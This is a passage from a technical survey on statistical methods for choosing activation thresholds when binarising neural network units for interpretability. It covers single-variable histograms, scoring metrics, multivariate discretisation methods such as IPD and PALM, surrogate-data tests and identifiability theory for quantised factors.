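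−Σ hₖ ln(hₖ / (n·wₖ)) + ln C(K, n) + ln (E choose K − 1)

Here n is the number of data points, K the number of bins, hₖ the number of points in bin k, and wₖ its width. The first term is lower when the histogram fits the data better. The second penalizes flexibility, where C(K, n) measures how well histograms with K bins can fit any n data points, including pure noise. The third is the length of the code needed to state which K − 1 of the E candidate cuts the histogram uses. Yang and colleagues explain that the search first finds the best-fitting cuts for each number of bins, then chooses the number with the lowest total.

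The 20 activations have a total of 28.5 with one bin, 4.2 with the best two-bin histogram and 7.7 with the best three-bin histogram, so the method chooses two bins. It cuts at 0.14, which puts the activation of 0.15 in the upper bin. The only candidate cuts here are midpoints between neighbouring values, and the next one, at 0.575, would extend the dense lower bin across a long empty range and make the fit worse.

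*A Unified MDL-based Binning and Tensor Factorization Framework for PDF Estimation* (2025) describes an alternative that places two candidate cuts in each gap, as close as possible to the values on either side. With these candidates, the best two-bin cut falls just above 0.15, so four tokens are on instead of five.

We can't read the number of states from the number of bins either, because the method assumes only that density is roughly constant within each bin, so a smooth slope needs many bins. In one test in the 2025 framework, with 10,000 data points, the best histogram had 19 bins. It fitted the true distribution better than 20 equal bins did, but we can't tell from it which of its 18 cuts, if any, separates off from on. Large datasets also require a lot of computation. *Fast and fully-automated histograms for large-scale data sets* (2022) puts an exact calculation at n² steps or more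 for n data points, which means about a trillion steps for a million activations.

### The dip test

An analyst can use Hartigan's dip test to check whether the data have more than one peak, but the test does not produce a threshold. The cumulative distribution of the data gives the share of values at or below each point. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution. The analyst then checks how often samples of the same size from a flat distribution have a dip at least as large. If they rarely do, the data probably have more than one peak.

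The 20 activations have a dip of 0.025, the lowest possible value for 20 points. A second peak would require the values to crowd together again somewhere above zero, but the distance between neighbours never shrinks as it goes from 0.02 to 0.85 and then to 1. All the other rules found a cut even though the dip test gives no sign of a second peak. Two groups could still produce a single peak, but bimodality can't be used to justify any of the six cuts.

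A large dip can also be misleading, because the spike that a ReLU creates at zero counts as a peak. If the values before the ReLU follow one bell curve whose mean is one standard deviation above zero, the ReLU sets about 16% of them to zero, and the density has a second peak at the mean. With several thousand tokens, the dip test would reject a single peak unless the analyst ran it on the values before the ReLU.

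### Single cuts and activation ranges in image models

Interpretability researchers have mostly used top fractions. *Network Dissection* (2017) set a threshold for each unit in an image classifier so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, exceeded it. This gave a mask for each image, marking where the unit was on. The method compared these masks with regions people had labelled with concepts such as "sky" or "dog", and scored each pair by intersection over union (IoU), the area in both the mask and the region divided by the area in either. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

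*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this requirement surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples shown have an IoU of at most 0.3. The requirement is low partly because of the 0.5% rule. If a concept covers 5% of the image area, a mask covering 0.5% can have an IoU of at most 0.1, even if it lies entirely within the concept. If the concept covers 20%, as sky might in outdoor scenes, the maximum is 0.025, so no unit could qualify as a detector. The fixed fraction therefore limits which concepts the method can find. The paper also objects that matching a unit to a concept does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept, and this objection is harder to answer.

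*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) kept the binary masks but matched them to logical formulas, such as "water AND NOT blue", instead of single concepts. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco replaced the single threshold with five activation ranges. They used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into these ranges and searched for the best formula for each one. Most of their results come from the last layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier with ReLU units.

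The lowest range looked most like an off state. For 93% of the 128 units examined, it had a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", the same kind that the method produced for untrained networks. The second range had a generic formula for 37% of units, and the top three for 1% or fewer. In a layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, the generic formulas appeared in the middle range, around zero. This makes it more likely that generic formulas reflect activations near zero than an artefact of always labelling the lowest range.

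Above the lowest range, many units responded to different things at different strengths. One matched streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By an admittedly subjective judgement, about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in the 2020 work, which looked only at the highest activations. A single threshold at the top 0.5% would count most of these intermediate responses as off.

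The five ranges are not evidence of five states. La Rosa and colleagues chose five because more ranges mostly repeated the same formulas with lower scores. K-means would also divide a smooth distribution into five. The formulas didn't match the activations closely either, with an average IoU of 0.09 in the highest range.

### Choosing alpha and scoring the result

After reducing a neuron's activations to bits, analysts often describe its on state in words and score how well the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring metrics from this literature. Suppose a neuron is on for dogs and cats, and someone describes it as an "animal" neuron. Under their definitions, recall gives this overly broad description a perfect score because every input that turns the neuron on contains an animal. Precision gives a perfect score to "dog", even though the neuron is also on for cats.

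They turned this example into two sanity checks. Both start from the correct labels for a neuron's concept. The first removes half of the positive labels at random, and the second adds as many false positive labels as there are true ones. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. They ran the checks on eight sets of units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. The table shows how often the score dropped for the real units.

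| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures came from rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs and half of its labels disappear, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The top-alpha rule with a small α makes every on state rare, so an unsuitable metric can make almost any description of a thresholded neuron look good. Even correlation failed when it was calculated on a sample of half top activations and half random ones, a common shortcut in work on language models.

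In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct concept was known, such as the final-layer neurons for a classifier's categories, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. For each metric that needed a threshold, they chose the α that worked best on a random 5% of the neurons and reported results for the other 95%. Correlation scored 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, both using the full activations. IoU, which needs binarised activations, scored 0.81, and recall scored 0.67. They suggest that binarising loses information and that no single α suits all neurons.

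Choosing α this way is sound for comparing metrics, but it is no longer unsupervised, because the known concepts determine which α is best. For hidden layers, the paper fixes α at 0.005 and defines the "correct" concept as the one with the highest IoU at that threshold. It also warns that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. Neither procedure can show how often an unknown state occurs.

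### Useful bits without discovered states

Binarised activations can be useful whether or not they correspond to real states. In the doctoral thesis *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, Jamil (2025) represents each image by a bit vector that records which units in a ReLU layer are active. Jamil argues that the size of an activation can obscure whether the unit takes part, and reports that the bit vectors take up 60 times less space than the original activations.

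The thesis uses them in a method called Quant-CAM, which produces heat maps of the image regions that most influence a classifier's prediction. The deletion test removes the regions a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier loses confidence. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds those regions back. On ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, Quant-CAM did 8% better than Score-CAM, an established method, on the deletion test and 2% better on the insertion test. It took minutes instead of hours and performed about as well as methods that use gradients.

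These results show that knowing which units are active is often enough to find the important parts of an image, but not that the network ignores how active those units are. Replacing a 32-bit or 64-bit number with a single bit saves a comparable amount of space whether or not the activations are graded. A heat map can also remain useful after losing a good deal of detail. Showing that the units are switches would require intervening on the activations.

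### What one variable leaves out

The top-alpha rule cannot discover a neuron's firing rate, because the analyst chooses it in advance. With α = 0.005, a neuron that detects a common word and one that detects a rare chemical name are both on for 0.5% of tokens. Otsu's method, mixtures and description-length histograms estimate the rate, but their estimates depend on their assumptions. In the example with 20 activations, the estimates range from 15% for Otsu's method to 25% for the histogram.

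Like all univariate methods, these rules also miss structure in the relations between variables. Shuffling a neuron's activations among the tokens would not change the threshold.

Suppose the activations of neurons A and B are each spread evenly from 0 to 10. A is above 7 exactly when B is, but the two are otherwise unrelated. Both histograms are flat, so the dip test finds no second peak. Otsu's method sets both thresholds at 5, and the top 5% rule sets them at 9.5. But a plot of A against B shows two squares that touch only at (7, 7), so the right threshold for both neurons is clearly 7.

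## Choosing thresholds jointly from many variables

The *same-sign square* is a simpler example of a threshold that depends on the relation between two variables. Its points (A, B) are uniformly distributed over the parts of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] where A and B have the same sign. Each variable alone is uniform, but cutting both at 0 captures the relation between them.

*Mutual information* measures how much of the relation a pair of cuts captures. If the cuts produce the bits a and b, their mutual information is

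H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b)

where the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so mutual information is the amount by which knowing one bit reduces the uncertainty about the other.

| | Both cuts at 0 | A at 0.5, B at 0 | Both cuts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Only a on | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
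| Only b on | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Both on | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| H(a) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| H(b) | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| H(a, b) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

With both cuts at 0, the bits share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit of information. Moving A's cut to 0.5 lowers this to 0.81 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits, and moving B's cut as well reduces it to almost zero.

High mutual information does not prove that there is a switch. Suppose A and B are still uniform with a correlation of 0.75, as in the same-sign square, but now rise and fall together gradually, like two correlated normal variables. Cutting both at 0 gives 0.24 bits of mutual information and cutting both at 0.5 gives 0.19, so a search for the most informative cuts would again favour 0. The two cases differ in how much information the cuts lose. In the same-sign square, the continuous variables share exactly 1 bit, and the cuts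 at 0 keep all of it. In the graded version, they share 0.64 bits and the cuts keep only 37%, so knowing the exact value of A would help to predict B even if we already knew which side of the cut A was on.

### Scoring the cuts together with a network

Monti and Cooper build the first of these cases into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each continuous variable depends only on its own hidden discrete variable, and all other arrows run between discrete variables. Once the discrete value is known, the exact continuous value therefore doesn't improve predictions about the other variables. Monti and Cooper do not claim that data usually arise this way, but they give a radio dial as a plausible example, since it turns continuously but receives stations at only a limited number of frequencies.

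Their score for a set of cuts has two parts. The continuous part is higher when narrow intervals contain many data points, because each point in an interval of width w adds −log w. The discrete part is the log probability of the discretised data under the network. It falls as the number of intervals grows, but by less if the variables predict each other. The table gives the score, in bits, for 1,000 points from the same-sign square. Higher totals are better.

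| Cuts | Network | Continuous part | Discrete part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A → B | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Both at 0 | No arrow | 0 | −2,009 | −2,009 |
| Both at 0 | A → B | 0 | −1,023 | −1,023 |
| A at 0.5, B at 0 | A → B | −189 | −1,517 | −1,706 |

If the network has no arrow between A and B, cutting at 0 gives a slightly worse score than not cutting. With the arrow, the same cuts improve the score by nearly 1,000 bits. This is 23 bits less than the mutual information of 1 bit multiplied by the number of points, because the network's probabilities are not known in advance.

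The best cuts depend on the network, so an analyst who changes the network has to choose the cuts again. A simple search finds the best cuts for one variable while keeping the other variables' cuts fixed, then moves to the next variable, and continues cycling through them until the score stops improving. In the same-sign square, this works quickly from a poor start. If A starts with a cut at 0.5, the best cut for B is at 0, and the best cut for A is then also at 0. But if neither variable starts with a cut, the search gets stuck, because an undivided A has only one state and no cut on B can help predict it.

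A variable with N distinct values has 2^(N−1) possible sets of cuts, so Monti and Cooper rely on approximate search. Binarisation is much easier because it uses only one cut per variable. Monti and Cooper's paper contains no experiments. Their later work uses a latent (unobserved) variable to represent the relations among the other variables.

### Comparing neighbouring intervals

Bay published a method in 2001 that does not need a network. *Toward Unsupervised Correlation Preserving Discretization* (Mehta, Parthasarathy and Yang, 2005) describes it as first dividing every variable into many narrow intervals. The method then merges two neighbouring intervals whenever the other variables have similar distributions in both, and stops when no such pair remains.

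In the same-sign square, we could start by dividing A's range into twenty intervals of width 0.1. B is uniform from −1 to 0 in the ten intervals below zero, and from 0 to 1 in the ten above. Adjacent intervals merge when B has the same distribution in both, so the only cut left is at 0, which is the correct place for it.

Deciding whether two distributions are similar is harder when there are many other variables. Bay's method looks for combinations of values that are more common in one interval than in the other. Nguyen (2015), in *Non-parametric Methods for Correlation Analysis in Multivariate Data*, objects that most combinations of continuous values are rare, so the method raises many false alarms. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

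### Cutting along principal components

Mehta and colleagues avoid these comparisons by computing the correlation between every pair of variables and using the results to find the data's principal components. These are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the data vary along them. They keep enough components to cover 90% of the variance, project the data onto each one, and use clustering to find cuts along it.

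Each original variable then gets its cuts from the component to which it contributes most. To convert a cut to a value of the variable, one can either multiply the cut by the cosine of the angle between the component and the variable or average the variable's values at the data points nearest to the cut.

This works on the same-sign square. The first component runs along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the projected points form two humps that meet at 0. A cut between the humps gives a cut at 0 on both variables.

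Choosing thresholds from principal components fails when variables depend on each other without being correlated. Suppose A, B and C are uniform over the parts of a cube centered at 0 where their product is positive. The signs of any two determine the sign of the third, so all three should have a cut at 0. But any two of them are independent, so every correlation is zero and the principal components don't indicate where to cut. Mehta and colleagues motivate their method with a similar problem, in which a point's class depends on whether two uncorrelated variables agree.

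Their tests also show that methods with similar aims can choose different cuts. In data on adults' work and income, Bay's method puts ages 33 to 41 in one interval, while theirs adds a cut at 37. The groups on either side of that cut differ, as 26% of people aged 34 to 37 had never married, compared with 13% of those aged 38 to 40. For capital gains, Bay's method cuts at $5,178, the cosine version of the new method cuts at $12,745, and the nearest-neighbour version cuts at about $7,300 and $10,000. The cosine and nearest-neighbour versions use the same components and differ only in how they carry the cuts back to the original variables.

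### Interaction-preserving discretisation

Nguyen's method, interaction-preserving discretisation or IPD, returns to Bay's idea but replaces the search for unusual combinations with a distance. It starts by dividing each variable into about √n intervals that contain equal numbers of points, so 10,000 points give 100 intervals of 100 points. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, it then computes

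√ ∫ (P(y) − Q(y))² dy

Here y is a list of values, one for each of the other variables. P(y) is the share of points in the first interval for which each of these variables is at or below its value in y, and Q(y) is the corresponding share in the second interval. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and computing it requires no assumption about their shape. In the same-sign square, the true distance is √(2/3), or about 0.82, for the two intervals that meet at 0, and zero for every other pair of neighbouring intervals.

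IPD then looks for the set of merged intervals with the shortest description. The description records where the cuts are and where each original interval falls within the merged ones, and it includes a penalty for each pair of dissimilar neighbours placed in the same merged interval. An exact algorithm finds the best merge for each variable. A faster one, which repeatedly makes the most useful single merge, came within about 10% of the exact result in Nguyen's tests.

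The main test of whether IPD finds known cuts extends the cube example to seven variables. Six were uniform from −0.5 to 0.5, and the sign of the seventh depended on whether an even or odd number of the six were positive. The dataset had 10,000 points, and Nguyen added 93 irrelevant variables and 10% noise. IPD placed one cut within 0.05 of zero on each of the seven relevant variables and none on the other 93. A single-variable description-length histogram found no cuts on the seven, while Mehta and colleagues' method added false cuts to all 100 variables. Nguyen reports similar results when 60 variables determine the sign of another and 300 more are irrelevant.

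The real data had no known cuts to recover, so Nguyen measured how useful the discretised data were for other tasks. The table gives average scores on labelled datasets from sources such as motion sensors and building energy records.

| Data used | Finding outliers | Predicting classes |
|---|---|---|
| IPD, exact version | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Mehta and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Single-variable histogram | 0.27 | 0.64 |
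| Original continuous data | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The first column is average precision and the second is accuracy. Outlier detection on the continuous data used a different algorithm, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of discretisation. The classification results are easier to interpret because the classifier was the same throughout. They show that IPD lost little or none of the information the classifier needed. However, IPD can divide a variable into many intervals, so these scores do not show that any variable had two states.

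One of IPD's settings could cause problems on neural data. IPD counts the largest two thirds of each variable's distances as large, because Nguyen found no fixed limit that suited every dataset. This means two thirds of the pairs of neighbouring intervals count as dissimilar, even if the variable is unrelated to all the others. An individual "dissimilar" label is therefore not evidence of a boundary, though the description length can still favour merging the intervals.

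### Histograms in two dimensions

Yang and colleagues extend description-length histograms from one variable to two. Their penalty for flexibility depends only on the number of points and the number of regions, so it is the same in two dimensions as in one, but the search is harder. Their algorithm, PALM, divides the whole area along one axis, then divides each strip along the other, and alternates until no further cut shortens the description. It then merges neighbouring regions where merging shortens it further. Merged regions don't have to be rectangles, so their edges can follow a diagonal or a curve in small steps.

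Yang and colleagues tested PALM on random histograms with known regions. The average squared error in its density estimates fell from 0.00148 with 100,000 points to 0.00051 with five million. For data from a two-dimensional normal distribution, a regular grid needed about five times as many regions to match PALM's accuracy. The published version also reports that PALM predicted unseen data better than kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method, on three sets of spatial data.

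They also compared PALM with IPD on a square divided by one vertical and one horizontal line, with the same number of points spread evenly in each of the four rectangles. PALM was more accurate on small samples. As the sample grew, PALM converged on the true lines, while IPD kept adding regions. This may be because IPD starts with more intervals when the sample is larger and always counts two thirds of the neighbouring pairs as dissimilar, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

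This test does not show which method is better at finding dependence, because its two variables are independent. Half of the points lie to the left of the vertical line, and on each side of that line, half lie below the horizontal one. The lines mark changes in density, which PALM should find, but there is no interaction between the variables for IPD to preserve. IPD should therefore have made no cuts by its own standard, and its extra regions are a failure by either method's standard.

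PALM has the opposite weakness on the same-sign square. Its objective is right for this problem, since the correct regions would shorten the description of 1,000 points by nearly 1,000 bits. But the first step of its search considers only one axis, and the points are uniform along that axis, so it should stop without finding a cut.

### Why the methods choose different cuts

A cut that describes one variable's density well can describe its relation to another variable poorly. Suppose 80% of a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% evenly between 1 and 5. A second neuron is uniform from 0 to 1 when the first is below 3, and uniform from 1 to 2 when it is above 3. The second neuron has a cut at 1. The table shows how many bits per token each possible cut on the first neuron would save.

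| Cut on the first neuron | From density | From dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.67 |

A histogram of the first neuron would suggest a cut at 1, where its density changes. Bay's method and IPD compare what happens to the second neuron, so they should cut at 3. Monti and Cooper's score includes the gain from both cuts. With enough data it would select both, but if the analyst allows only one, it selects the cut at 1. Restricting a joint method to a single threshold can therefore move that threshold away from the point where the two neurons change together.

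Other methods have different aims. Wang, Kumar and Song (2025), in *Cluster-Preserving Multivariate Joint Grid Discretization*, provide software that searches for a grid that keeps existing clusters separate. Boley and Kariryaa, in *On the Intuitiveness of Common Discretization Methods*, judge cuts by how well they match human intuition. The word "multivariate" can be misleading. For example, the whole-dataset mode in the software by Alexandre et al. fits a single distribution to the pooled values of all variables and ignores which values occur together.

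*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery (2026)* notes that most discretisation methods still leave the analyst to choose the number and position of the cuts, and that these choices vary enough between studies to make results hard to reproduce. An analyst searching for on/off states should therefore state the criterion for choosing cuts before looking at them. Dependence is the relevant criterion for a claim that two neurons switch together, while density is more relevant to a claim that a single neuron has two groups of activations.

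### From small datasets to a layer of neurons

Mehta, Nguyen, Yang and their colleagues experimented on synthetic data, public datasets, building records and map locations, not neural activations. The largest of Nguyen's real datasets has 540 variables, and Yang and colleagues consider only two variables at a time. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small form about 4.7 million pairs (3,072 × 3,071 / 2).

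PALM took about 36 minutes on a desktop computer to process 14,219 taxi destinations. At that speed, processing all the pairs in one layer would take over 300 years. IPD's running time grows as m²n^1.5 for m variables and n points, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵ steps for one layer and a million tokens, ignoring the constant factor. Mehta and colleagues' method needs roughly m²n + m³ steps, or about 9 × 10¹², a thousand times fewer, but it depends on correlations and fails on the cube.

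Considering many neurons together also requires far more data. Thirty binarised neurons have about a billion possible on/off patterns, so a million tokens would leave at least 99.9% of them unobserved. IPD doesn't count patterns, but its distance depends on how many points are below a given value on every other variable at once. If 20 unrelated neurons each have a 50% chance of being below their value, only about one token in a million is below all 20. Nguyen's success with 300 irrelevant variables is encouraging, but those data were designed to have sharp boundaries.

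An analyst could reduce the problem by studying a small set of neurons, such as the eight that Balogh binarised. Choosing the neurons is then part of the search, so if the analyst picks the most strongly related neurons in a sample and tests their thresholds on the same sample, the result will look stronger than it is.

Tokens also provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would, because tokens from the same text share a topic, a style and often words. Suppose 1,000 texts contain 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron's activations on two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.05. The neuron's average over the million tokens is about as precise as an average over 20,000 independent ones. Yang and colleagues' formula assumes independent points, so it would overstate the evidence for each new region if applied to tokens, and could add cuts that only separate one group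 of texts from another.

### Held-out texts and resampled cuts

The simplest safeguard is to choose the thresholds on one set of texts and measure their mutual information on another. Each text has to go entirely into one set, because otherwise tokens from the same passage would appear in both.

Searching for the best cut produces apparent relations even in pure noise. Suppose two neurons are unrelated and one has a fixed cut, while the analyst tries every cut on the other, except those in the top and bottom 10% of its values, and keeps the one with the strongest association. More than a third of such pairs would pass a significance test that should pass only 5%. Searching for both cuts makes the problem worse. The test is valid again if the chosen cuts are kept fixed and tested on new texts.

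Resampling shows how precisely the data determine the cut. The analyst randomly draws a sample of the same size from the original texts, with replacement, repeats the whole search, and does this several hundred times. With 1,000 points from the same-sign square, neighbouring values of A are on average only 0.002 apart, so the cuts should all fall very close to 0. In the graded version, cuts over a wide range do almost equally well, so the chosen cut should vary much more. A large enough sample would make the cut stable there too, so stability is necessary for a sharp threshold but does not prove that there is one.

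### Surrogate data

Testing on held-out texts cannot distinguish a switch from a graded relation, because both would recur in new data. The graded version of the square would give about 0.24 bits no matter how many new samples were drawn. Shuffling one neuron's activations among the tokens cannot distinguish them either, because it destroys the whole relation between the neurons, so any two correlated neurons would score higher than the shuffled data.

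A better comparison uses surrogate data, which are artificial activations with the same single-neuron distributions and correlations as the real ones but no joint switch. To make them, the analyst draws a set of correlated normal variables, one for each neuron. The analyst then replaces each variable's smallest value with the neuron's smallest real activation, its second smallest value with the second smallest activation, and so on. This gives each variable the neuron's real distribution, including any spike at zero. It also changes the correlations slightly, so the analyst must adjust the correlations of the normal variables until the final ones match. For the same-sign square, the normal variables need a correlation of 0.765 to give the surrogate data a correlation of 0.75.

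The analyst then runs the same complete search on the surrogates as on the real data. In surrogates for the same-sign square, the two variables share about 0.24 bits when cut at 0, compared with 1 bit in the real data. The difference of 0.76 bits is evidence of a sharp boundary that correlation alone would not produce. For the graded pair, the difference would be close to zero. Researchers use the same reasoning in modern taxometric analysis when they compare their data with a simulated continuum.

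Surrogate tokens from the same text should also resemble each other as much as real ones do. One way to do this is to build each normal value from a part shared by all tokens in the text and a part specific to that token, and to match the correlations of each part separately. Without this step, the surrogates would vary too little from one sample to the next, and ordinary differences between texts could be mistaken for switches.

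Even a large difference rules out only the kind of graded relation that correlated normal variables can reproduce. Two neurons could be related through a different smooth curve, and their cuts would then also share more information than the surrogates predict. Mixed datasets can also mislead, as with the code-and-prose neuron. Many such neurons would appear to switch together, so joint methods would find consistent cuts across all of them. Repeating the analysis on prose and code separately would reveal this problem.

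### Correcting for millions of pairs

If none of the 4.7 million pairs in a layer had a joint threshold, a test with a 1% error rate would still report about 47,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so to keep the chance of any false report below 5%, each pair would need a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Estimating a p-value that small directly would take around 100 million surrogate datasets.

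The analyst can reduce the computation by looking only at the largest result in each surrogate layer. For every pair, the analyst subtracts the average mutual information in the surrogates, so that strongly correlated pairs do not dominate. The largest remaining value in each of, say, 200 surrogate layers then shows how high the best of 4.7 million pairs can score without any joint switch. A real pair counts only if its remaining value exceeds the largest value in 95% of those layers. This takes about 940 million pairwise searches, which is feasible with a simple search over two cuts but not with PALM.

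It also accounts for the overlap between pairs. If 100 neurons all reflect the same state, they form 4,950 pairs, all of which could pass the significance test. The number of significant pairs is therefore a poor guide to the number of states in the layer.

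## When data determine the thresholds

Neurons are only one possible set of variables to threshold. If a network's features lie along other directions, or along curves, an analyst has to find the features and their thresholds at the same time. Two analysts could then describe the same activations equally well with different features and disagree about whether a feature is on for a given token. If both descriptions predict exactly the same distribution of activations, more data will not resolve the disagreement.

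A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to stated ambiguities such as order and sign. Proofs of identifiability usually assume that some unobserved variables, the factors, pass through an unknown function f, the mixing, to produce the observations:

X = f(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_d)

Here X could be a layer's activation vector, and the factors could be the strengths of d features. The analyst sees X but not the factors or f. The proofs also assume that the analyst has unlimited data and therefore knows the exact distribution of X.

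### Factors that no amount of data can separate

Suppose two independent factors each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane by 30° gives two new variables with the same joint distribution. We cannot tell from the data which pair is the true one. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, review what mathematicians have proved about such cases. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and invertible, independent factors that don't follow bell curves are identifiable up to order and scale.

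Nonlinear mixing is much worse. For example, a swirl can turn every point in the plane of the same two factors around the origin by 90° times the square of its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), (1.41, 0) moves to (−1.41, 0), and (2, 0) makes a full turn. The swirl is smooth and reversible, preserves area, and keeps every point on a circle of constant density, so the new coordinates again follow two independent bell curves. But with a threshold at 0 on the first coordinate, the point that started at (1.41, 0) is on before the swirl and off after it.

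Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent factors are not identifiable under a general nonlinear mixing. Buchholz and colleagues strengthened the result in 2022. For any sufficiently smooth density, one can move points along the lines of equal density without changing the distribution, just as the swirl moves points along circles. An analyst therefore could not recover the factors even if they knew the factors' exact distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that if the lines of equal density cross a threshold, the same movement carries some points across it but not others, so the on/off states are not identifiable either.

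Most researchers respond by making more assumptions. *Provable Subspace Identification Under Post-Nonlinear Mixtures* (2022) lists the two usual choices, which are to assume that extra information is observed alongside the data or to restrict the form of the mixing. An analyst who wants to discover unknown states in a network often has neither the extra information nor grounds for restricting the mixing.

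### Jumps in the density

Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead ask for less. They give up the exact value of each factor and recover only the interval it falls in, which they write as

Q(z; T) = Σₖ 1[z ≥ Tₖ]

where T is a list of thresholds and each bracket equals 1 if z reaches the threshold Tₖ and 0 otherwise. Q is simply the number of thresholds that z reaches. With T = (0.5, 2.0), the values 0.3, 1.2 and 3 become 0, 1 and 2. A single threshold gives ordinary binarisation.

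The thresholds lie where the density of the factors jumps. A steep slope is not enough to determine a threshold, because a smooth map can flatten any slope. For example, replacing each value of a variable with the share of values below it produces a flat density. If the original density is smooth and positive, this map is smooth and invertible, so an analyst who sees only its output cannot detect the slope. But a jump in the original density would put a kink in the map, so the map would not be smooth.

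An *independent discontinuity* at Zᵢ = τ is a jump in the joint density that occurs at τ whatever the values of the other factors, though its size and direction may depend on them. Suppose we change the same-sign square so that the density is 0.45 where A and B have the same sign and 0.05 where they have opposite signs. As A increases past 0, the density rises from 0.05 to 0.45 if B is positive and falls from 0.45 to 0.05 if B is negative. The same holds for B by symmetry, so both variables have an independent discontinuity at 0, even though each is uniform on its own and their correlation is 0.6. Earlier work on nonlinear mixing often required the factors to be independent, but real-world properties seldom are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of cows, which tend to appear on grass, and camels, which tend to appear on sand.

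### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The mixing f is a diffeomorphism, which means that it is smooth and invertible and its inverse is smooth.
- The factors are continuous and have a joint density.
- The support, which is the region where this density is positive, is connected. One can travel between any two points inside it without leaving.
- The jumps in the density form a finite grid. Each factor has at least one independent discontinuity, each of these cuts the support into exactly two pieces, and there are no other jumps.
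- The grid has a backbone, which consists of one cut per factor. These cuts all meet at a single point, and each of them also crosses every cut on the other factors.

The original same-sign square fails the third assumption because its two halves touch only at a corner. The softened version meets all the assumptions on the factors, and the cuts A = 0 and B = 0 form its backbone.

The analyst then looks for a smooth invertible map g from the observations back to d variables that makes the jumps in their density again form a grid parallel to the axes. By the theorem, such a map exists, and every such map recovers the correct quantised factors, up to their order and the direction of each axis. In the softened square, any suitable g sorts the points into the same four groups. The analyst cannot tell which variable was originally A or which side of a cut to call "on", and g can still move the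 points around within each group.

The proof follows the grid through f and then g. The density at each new point is the density at the old point multiplied by a factor for how much the combined map stretches or squeezes the space there. This factor varies smoothly and is never zero, so it cannot create or remove a jump in the density. The combined map therefore sends the old grid, as a set of points, exactly onto the new one.

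The map must also send each cut into a single cut. The image of a cut is a smooth surface inside the new grid, and a smooth surface cannot turn the right-angled corner between one cut and another. The same argument applied to the inverse map shows that the image fills the whole new cut.

The backbone then determines which cuts belong to the same factor. Its cuts all meet at one point, so their images do too. Parallel cuts never meet, so each image must lie on a different axis. Any other cut on factor 1 crosses the backbone cuts of all the other factors, so its image must lie on the same axis as the image of factor 1's backbone cut. The region below a factor's first threshold lies inside the region below its second, and the map preserves this nesting, so it either keeps the order of the factor's thresholds or reverses it.

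Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that the theorem does not cover factors that are themselves discrete. A factor that takes only the values 0 and 1, for example, has no density that could jump. A jump marks a point where values on one side are abruptly more common than values on the other. It does not mean that there are two groups, or that anything downstream responds differently to the two sides.

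Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that physical equilibria produce such jumps. For example, people mostly stand or lie and seldom tilt at 45°, whatever is in the background. The team also found steep, axis-parallel changes in the density of stellar magnitude and planet radius in NASA's exoplanet archive, and of joint angles in motion-capture recordings. These examples make the assumption plausible for some measured quantities, but each involves only two variables that someone had already chosen to measure. As a first test, the team used a linear map to mix two artificial factors whose correlation was 0.61. A criterion that aligned the steepest slopes in the density with the axes recovered the grid, while a standard method for independent factors left it rotated and sheared.

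### Turning the theorem into a method

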